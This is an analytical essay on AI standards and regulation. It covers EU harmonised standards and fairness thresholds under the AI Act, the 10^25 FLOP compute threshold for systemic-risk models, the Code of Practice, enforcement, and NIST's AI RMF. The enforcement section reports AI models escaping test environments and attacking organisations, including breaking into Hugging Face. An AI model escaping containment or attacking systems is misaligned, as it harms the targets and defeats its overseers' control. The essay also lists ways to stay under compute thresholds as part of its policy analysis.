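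The Commission argues that industry should have a central role in writing the standards, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users. That is a good reason to include companies, but the standards will also affect job applicants and benefit claimants, who have no comparable role in writing them.

EU law requires the standards bodies to accommodate wider interests, and the EU funds four organisations to represent them. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. It contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly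 follows the work from a distance. Other groups also take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

These organisations can propose wording, argue for it and comment on drafts, but EU law doesn't give them a vote, and the national bodies decide whether to approve a standard. Their funding is also limited. ANEC receives on average €1.37 million a year from the EU and the trade unions €366,000, which has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. Such groups have no official right to take part in the international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, according to Gornet and Maxwell, although about a third of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's come from those bodies. In one important case, the Commission rejected an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duties,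 because it had a different purpose and concept of risk.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to follow the debate. Working documents stay within the bodies involved, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, except where official minutes do so. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered as observers, who advise on the law but neither vote nor draft. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted participants to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which include disclosing interests. The Commission refused, partly because those rules would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and so any company that sells AI. That is a weak reason for not naming the companies, even if it explains why the Commission won't exclude them.

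The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but two days later she called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

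### Two court cases

The dispute over access depends on whether a harmonised standard is a private document or a piece of law. The Court of Justice addressed this in 2016 in a case about a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, which can swell. The companies disagreed over whether the stone met an Irish standard based on a European one. The Court held that it could interpret the European standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its duty to monitor the drafting and check the result. A court hearing a discrimination claim could therefore ask the Court of Justice what a clause in a harmonised standard on AI bias means.

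If standards are law, people should be able to read them, but the standards bodies hold the copyright and usually charge for copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. Gornet and Maxwell note that the ruling doesn't abolish the copyright, and that it is unclear whether the Commission must publish every standard or only provide copies on request.

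The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the public has no similar claim to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. This is plausible because a draft has no legal effect, but it means that the right of access begins only after the committee has made its choices. Anyone can comment during the enquiry, but they see a nearly finished text and not the alternatives the committee rejected.

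### What a standard should leave open

Standards for AI have to deal with ideas like fairness, about which people disagree. In another article from 2024, on what they call three pathways for standardisation, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt ask what the standards bodies should do about this:

- **Decide the disputed questions themselves.** A committee could fix the largest acceptable gap between the selection rates of men and women. Providers would have a clear rule, but technical experts without a democratic mandate would have made a moral choice for everyone.
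- **Follow existing consensus.** Laux and colleagues find that one large standards body has usually worked this way. Where no consensus exists, the standard stays vague and the developer decides, while the public may believe that experts have dealt with the problem.
- **Require "ethical disclosure by default".** Standards would set minimum levels of testing, documentation and public reporting. The people closer to each use, such as a hospital and its patients, would then have the information to judge whether a system is acceptable there.

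Laux and colleagues favour disclosure. This would help a hospital that can refuse to buy a system more than a job applicant who can't choose which software an employer uses. Disclosure helps the applicant only if someone with power over the employer acts on it.

Gornet and Maxwell similarly argue that a standard can list the known measures of fairness, describe how to carry out a risk assessment and set a common vocabulary. It should not specify which definition of fairness applies to a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable or how much accuracy a provider should give up to reduce it. They would leave those decisions to regulators and judges. A limit on unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and a company below it could call its system "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it.

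A harmonised standard that set a general threshold for indirect discrimination would give a fixed answer where the Court of Justice has asked judges to look at the circumstances. Jérôme De Cooman, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, discusses the Court's *Seymour-Smith* decision in a 2025 lecture, *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité par le Règlement (UE)*. The case concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. The Court thought this too small, at first sight, to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence if it persisted for long enough. It set no general threshold.

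Gornet and Maxwell are less convincing when they call thresholds nearly impossible for AI because its results are probabilistic and depend on the data and the situation. Engineers routinely set limits for uncertain events, including failure rates for machinery. The better objection to a threshold for discrimination is that a committee has no authority to choose it.

Leaving the threshold out creates another difficulty. If a standard required the CV company to calculate four fairness measures but set no limit for any of them, the company could comply even if it found that its software shortlisted men twice as often as equally qualified women. It would be absurd to presume that the company had done enough to reduce bias, as Article 10 requires. The presumption could sensibly cover only the testing. Gornet and Maxwell argue that drafters will always be drawn towards thresholds because harmonised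 standards have legal effects, and therefore doubt that standards on fundamental rights should serve as proof of compliance at all.

The Commission's checklist for assessing standards has the same tension. Under it, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable, which is close to Porter's mechanical objectivity. But a standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Drafters can meet both demands when they specify the strength of a lift cable. They probably can't for bias, because if they name one metric and one limit, they interpret what the law means by discrimination, and if they name several metrics and no limit, they leave the provider a choice.

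### The case for standards

Bisconti and Galisai accept much of this but still think standards are necessary. They argue that without standards, each provider would have to invent its own way to prove compliance, and inspectors would have no common basis for comparing systems. An engineer can do little with a duty to manage risk until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks.

They propose handling differences in context with two kinds of standard. General standards would prescribe methods and evidence for all AI systems, and additional standards for each field would set the thresholds. In their example, a general standard defines tests of how well a system performs on unfamiliar data. The standard for software that helps doctors decide which patients to see first then sets a minimum recall (which doctors call sensitivity) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients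 the software clears) for stated levels of disease in the population. A railway standard could use the same tests with different limits.

They also adapt the idea of a reproducible test. The same AI model can give different answers to the same question, so two laboratories can't expect identical outputs. The laboratories can fix the software version and random settings for a baseline measurement, then change the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the results vary. A system passes if the measured property, such as its error rate, stays stable within set limits. This test is more demanding than a single accuracy figure, and inspectors could repeat it.

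Bisconti and Galisai's proposal is strongest in medicine and transport, where professions already have methods for setting safety targets. Hiring has no comparable agreement on how many qualified applicants software may wrongly reject, or on how evenly those errors should be spread across groups. A committee on hiring software would have to make those choices itself, and so would face the problem Laux and colleagues describe. Bisconti and Galisai show how to fit a threshold to its setting, but they offer less guidance on who is entitled to choose it.

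As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets a public institution, the European Commission, write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It may do so if, for instance, no standards body accepts its request or the standards pay too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission would still need technical help, but citizens would at least know who had made the decision. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment.

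### Participation, results and process

De Cooman tests the system for input, output and throughput legitimacy. On input legitimacy, he doubts that rights to take part mean much to groups that lack money and votes. Outside groups chair some of JTC 21's work, which makes it more open in one respect than this suggests, but a chair who can't vote on the final text has influence only if others are willing to listen.

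To assess output legitimacy, he looks at how standards have performed elsewhere. They have worked well in telecommunications, where they aim to make equipment compatible. Their record on health is mixed. A French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although EU law required medical-grade material, and a German notified body had certified them. About 400,000 women worldwide were affected. The main cause was fraud, so the case isn't evidence that the standards themselves were bad, but it shows how little a certificate may prove when the checks consist largely of confirming that the right documents exist. Power made the same complaint about audits.

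De Cooman expects standards to be even less effective for fundamental rights. EU product law lets manufacturers assess their own goods on the grounds that they know the design best. A company that makes CV-screening software knows its code, but it may know little about discrimination law or how a rejection affects someone who has been out of work for a year. If the company wrongly declares that it complies, the authorities will find out only if they have reason to examine the system. De Cooman thinks it is too soon to call the AI standards a failure, which is fair, since the duties they support have not yet begun.

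De Cooman's objection on throughput legitimacy is constitutional. Since *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice has held that EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined powers whose use they can review. A later ruling allowed more discretion if courts could review the decisions. The Court can interpret a harmonised standard, as it did in *James Elliott*, but De Cooman argues that nobody can ask it to annul one, because a private body wrote it. At most, judges could examine the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference. The Commission points out that the European Parliament and member states can object to a published standard. That is a real safeguard, although the Commission decides how to respond to the objection.

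He concludes, much as Gornet and Maxwell do, that standards can legitimately spread good practice or specify what a company must disclose, but go too far when they define acceptable risk or the right balance between fairness and performance. The evidence from the committee fits this view. An expert group with uneven representation can reasonably decide what a test report should contain, but it needs a much stronger mandate to decide how much discrimination is tolerable.

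### How late standards moved the law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and the Act's high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The committee missed the first date by a wide margin. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two standards bodies took in October 2025. If the response to the public enquiry was positive, they could publish a standard without the final vote and deal with the comments in its next version. According to the law firm CMS, critics said that this and a smaller drafting circle weakened the principle of consensus, and some of the drafters expected serious harm. The fast-tracked drafts included those on datasets and bias. If an equality body found a mistake in the bias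 draft, the first version might therefore be published with the mistake still in it, and perhaps gain legal effect.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the law. Under its draft of the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have applied to Annex III uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and to regulated products after twelve months. If no confirmation came, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

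A movable start would have spared companies from having to comply before anyone had told them how. But when people gained protection would then have depended partly on the pace of a private committee, some of whose members work for companies the law regulates. Legislators dropped the condition and kept the two final dates, so the duties now start whether or not the standards are ready. According to the Council of the European Union, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline for Annex III uses.

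The change postponed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for regulated products by a year. In the law's preamble, the European Union (2026) blames late standards and delays in setting up national authorities for a heavier compliance burden than expected. EU law describes standards as voluntary, but legislators treated their absence as a reason to delay a law on fundamental rights. This supports the Advocate General's view that companies can't realistically do without standards.

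By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Most of the standards providers will need were still drafts, which have the prefix "prEN".

| Subject | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
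| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft |
| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The committee had also finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, a subject the Commission had not asked for.

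The formal vote on EN 18286, a quality management standard, closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the standard's reference. It was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to slides by the British standards body BSI (2026), its structure follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.

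The first harmonised standard for AI is thus about how a company organises its work. The CV company has to show that it has a procedure for testing its software, that someone is responsible for it and that staff keep records. Good procedures make the company more likely to notice a problem, and they give inspectors records to check. But two companies could have excellent quality systems even if one accepts twice as many wrongful rejections as the other.

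The standards on risk management and bias come closer to the disputed questions. A risk management standard can add steps, such as listing hazards and recording the reasons for each decision, but the provider would still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bias draft, whose title includes "concepts, measures and requirements", could require every provider to test for the same kinds of bias and report the results in the same form. That would be much better than letting each company choose a flattering metric. But the Commission's checklist discourages drafters from interpreting the law. Unless the final text goes further, the CV company will still have to decide whether equal selection rates or equal error rates matter more, and how large a gap it can defend.

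## The computing threshold for general-purpose models

Articles 9, 10 and 15 leave the figures to providers and standards bodies, but legislators wrote one number into the AI Act itself. When a developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a general-purpose AI model, EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. (A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion of them.) General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program, translate and advise, so legislators couldn't classify them by intended use as they had classified hiring software. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law instead regulates them according to their capabilities. The threshold uses computation as a measure of capability, and capability as a measure of danger,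 so its reliability depends on how good both measures are.

### From computation to legal duties

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

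The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as amended up to July 2026, puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

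A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. The provider may submit an argument with the notice that its model is an exception. If the model is mediocre, perhaps because it was trained on poor data, the provider could send benchmark results showing how far it falls behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission holds that such a model still poses risks that need managing. A dispute over computation may therefore become a dispute over benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues have raised doubts about their validity.

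To designate a model, the Commission must consider a list of criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output. They also include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one criterion concerns computation, although computation alone triggers the presumption. However, the number of parameters and the amount of data are also related to computation, because engineers use them to estimate it. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

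Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 sets no limit on how much systemic risk is acceptable.

### Working out the number

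Engineers usually estimate training computation with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. With 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

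70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The smaller model falls below the threshold, while the larger one is at 3.6 times the threshold. Both resemble real models from Meta. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25.

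The developer of the smaller model could cross the threshold with the same number of parameters by training on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of parameters used per token. The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by their effective speed and the time they ran.

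### Why legislators counted operations

In an influential 2024 defence of such thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that a model's capability tends to rise with the computation used to train it, that a developer can estimate this computation cheaply before training, and that outsiders could in principle verify it. They wanted to use computation as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also defends computation as an indirect but practical proxy. It rejects tests of a model's abilities as the main threshold because they can't cover every danger.

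The Commission's reasoning is similar. It calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when explaining its lower figure of 10^23, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Officials with the same training records should reach similar estimates, even if experts disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

Most outsiders don't have the records, though, so Epoch AI has to estimate the computation used to train many commercial models from their benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on figures the companies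 report themselves. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check such claims. Unlike outsiders, the Commission can demand the records and fine a company that gives false answers.

### Computation as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. She wrote that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, fine-tuning and tools can improve a model with little extra training computation. She preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and that include other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that computation is a crude measure, so they and Hooker disagree mainly about whether a crude filter is worth having.

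Later evidence supports Hooker on efficiency. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's figures also support Hooker. Llama 3 70B's benchmark scores matched those expected of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, about three times the true number and twice the threshold.

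The threshold also excludes inference, the computation a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem at length before replying. If a company lets a model write 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, each answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, but the figure for Article 51 stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists increasing inference computation as one of four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing model.

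The rules partly cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. The Commission treats the versions a provider distils from its own model as the same model, and its *Recital 111* counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. But producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, so a rival that had the 400-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens would add about 8 × 10^23 operations to its own total, some 2% of what it took to train the large model.

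Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that companies that modify someone else's model normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25, which is more than the threshold itself. Removing the model's safety training could take a tiny fraction of that amount.

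The link between capability and danger is weak for specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it despite the low figure. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose. That would be awkward under its guidelines, which use the ability to generate text, images or video as a criterion and give models of physical systems as an example of narrow ones.

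A threshold with these faults can still work as a filter. The provider of a harmless model caught by the threshold does some unnecessary testing and can ask for an exemption. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the mistake can be corrected only by designation, which requires the Commission to make the judgment about danger that the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

### How many models cross the line

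Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, and 22 more that might be. It stops around the middle of 2025, so the number today must be considerably higher. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably reach the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

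Legislators chose the threshold in 2023, when GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, was among the few models above it. By 2025 xAI had trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10^26. A model as good as GPT-4 was in 2023 now lags far behind the leaders, so its provider could argue that it no longer has "high impact capabilities", even though it is no less capable than before. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a reason for judging models against the current leaders, which is that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since companies can patch the flaws that older models can find, but less so for weapons, because a model's advice on making one doesn't become safer when a better model appears.

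The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to Bertuzzi, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

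*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. Of the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it. But Epoch AI expects more than 200 models to exceed it by 2030. A threshold tied to the largest training run so far would rise automatically as training runs grew, but a developer planning a model could not be sure whether the model would exceed it.

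Any new figure will also depend on how many companies the Commission can supervise. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### The Code of Practice and acceptable risk

The threshold determines which companies have to manage systemic risk, but those companies still need to know how much risk is too much. The main guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing it is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk.

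Under the safety chapter, each company writes its own framework. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company defines measurable tiers for these risks, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it is not, the company must not go ahead. The company sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It normally has to involve outside evaluators as well.

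The Code requires companies to measure but lets them propose the limit, as Article 9 does for high-risk systems. One company might release a model unless it can break into a well-defended network without human help, while another might draw the line at a small business's network. Both limits are measurable, but the same model could pass at the first company and fail at the second. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major regulatory framework has specified in measurable terms what "acceptable risk" means, and the Code has much the same gap. Discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks, so a company addresses it under this chapter only if it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk in its own analysis.

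Critics object that large companies help to write their own regulation. The Code's safety chapter resembles the voluntary frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model providers had separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while other participants had less access. However, the companies did not get everything they wanted, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. The criticism is more persuasive when applied to what happens after a company signs. Few organisations outside the leading laboratories have tested such models in depth, so the AI Office will often have to judge a company's limits against those of its competitors.

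The AI Office doesn't have to accept those limits. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

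The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

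In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The threshold had at least covered the right companies, since both had models above it on Epoch AI's list.

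By early December the Commission had only asked these two companies for information. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Their outcome may depend on when in a model's life the provider's duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and legal experts have questioned whether the law covers incidents during testing. But under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider should manage systemic risks from then on.

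## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: a voluntary document with wide authority

No organisation has to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and NIST cannot fine an AI company or take its model off the market, as the European Commission can. But the US Treasury has published a version of the framework for the financial sector, and a Texas law protects some companies that follow one of its companion documents. When the framework came out in January 2023, Andrew Burt, the founder of an AI law firm, thought it had a very good chance of defining the standard legal approach to AI risk, according to AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023).

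### Where the authority comes from

Congress ordered NIST to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary, "rights-preserving" and suitable for any sector or use. The mandate gives the framework some democratic basis, though Congress never voted on the finished text.

NIST can also draw on its reputation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (McBride, 2024) attributes the agency's success over more than a century to keeping politics away from science and concentrating on measurement. NIST describes its computing laboratory as a "neutral convener" of organisations that disagree about AI. NIST earned this reputation largely on questions that better measurement can settle, such as the length of a metal bar. But a lender and a rejected applicant may agree on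 every error rate of the lender's software and still disagree about whether it is fair.

The way NIST wrote the framework adds to its standing. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a page the agency updated as it worked, NIST asked for information in July 2021, held a workshop in October and published a concept paper in December. In 2022 it released two drafts and discussed each at a workshop. More than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and the agency calls the result a "consensus resource".

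NIST published the comments it received, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what they got. This is much harder with the European committee on AI standards, whose working documents are confidential. The American Civil Liberties Union told NIST in 2022 that communities affected by AI should have more than a "consultative" role and be key decision-makers. In the final text, organisations consult affected communities about their assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company willing to take more risks with its customers could therefore conclude that it needs to consult them less.

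Consensus was probably also easier to reach because NIST did not set acceptable error rates. Banks and civil-rights groups would have struggled to agree on a rate for lending software, but they could much more easily agree that a lender should choose one and write it down.

### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk much as the AI Act does, although NIST counts good consequences as well as bad ones. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

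- valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its results
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it works and what its results mean
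- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest. It words the last item carefully because it doesn't think reducing bias is enough to make a system fair. A model's predictions may be roughly even across ethnic groups while people with disabilities can't use it. NIST also looks for bias outside the data, in an organisation's habits and in how employees read scores.

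NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, with 72 subcategories. Suppose a lender wants software to screen applications for personal loans. Under Govern, the lender decides who is responsible for the software, trains the staff and sets up a way to hear from outsiders. Under Map, it records what the software is for, whom it could harm and how likely that harm is. It also sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims, and makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the software. Under Manage, it decides what to do about the results. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it or accept it, and it should be able to switch the software off.

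One of the Manage subcategories has organisations consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. This partly answers Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation seldom addresses whether to use a technology at all. But an organisation may choose which subcategories to apply and do so in almost any order, and NIST stresses that they are not a checklist.

### A loan-screening model under Measure

The lender tests its software on 10,000 old loans. The software would have rejected 900 of the 9,000 borrowers who repaid and 700 of the 1,000 who failed to repay. The lender then compares two groups of borrowers who repaid.

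| Good borrowers | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6,000 | 480 | 8% |
| Group B | 3,000 | 420 | 14% |
| Both | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |

Under Measure 1.1, the lender starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it "will not – or cannot" measure. It can't measure one important risk here, because it doesn't know whether the people it turned down in the past would have repaid. If its loan officers used to accept only the safest applicants from group B, the 3,000 good borrowers in the test are unlike the group B applicants the software will see next year. The lender can document this gap, but not how large the resulting error is.

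Measure 2.3 calls for evidence from conditions similar to those in which the lender will use the software, so loans from a time of low interest rates may be a poor test. Under Measure 2.5, the lender shows that the system is "valid and reliable". This includes construct validity, which NIST mentions under Map. Someone has to decide whether a borrower who fell ill, paid four months late and then repaid everything was a good or bad risk, and the software will learn from that decision.

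Under Measure 2.11, the lender evaluates fairness and bias, "and results are documented". It does what this subcategory describes once it records the 8% and 14%, and the same would be true if the figures were 8% and 40%. The subcategory on safety is stricter, because the remaining risk must not exceed the organisation's tolerance. For fairness, the tolerance matters only later, when the lender decides under Manage whether to use the software. With its gap of six percentage points, the software would fail if the lender had set a maximum of five and pass if it had set seven, and the framework allows either limit.

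Other subcategories involve people who did not build the software. Under Measure 1.3 they help to assess it, although they may be the lender's own staff. Measure 3.3 provides for applicants to report problems and appeal decisions, and for the lender to use what it learns when it evaluates the software. Appeals could fill part of the gap in the old data, since a rejected applicant might show that she has repaid similar loans elsewhere.

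The framework does not replace the law. Under Govern 1.1, the lender identifies its legal duties. A gap that violates American lending law remains illegal even if the lender has measured and documented it perfectly.

### What NIST concedes

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. It warns that a metric can oversimplify, ignore differences between groups, or pick up something unrelated to the harm, and that people can game it. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. Comparing software with human decision-makers is also difficult, because people and software do the work differently. If the lender's officers see only the difficult applications, for instance, their error rate will look worse than that of software that also handles the easy ones.

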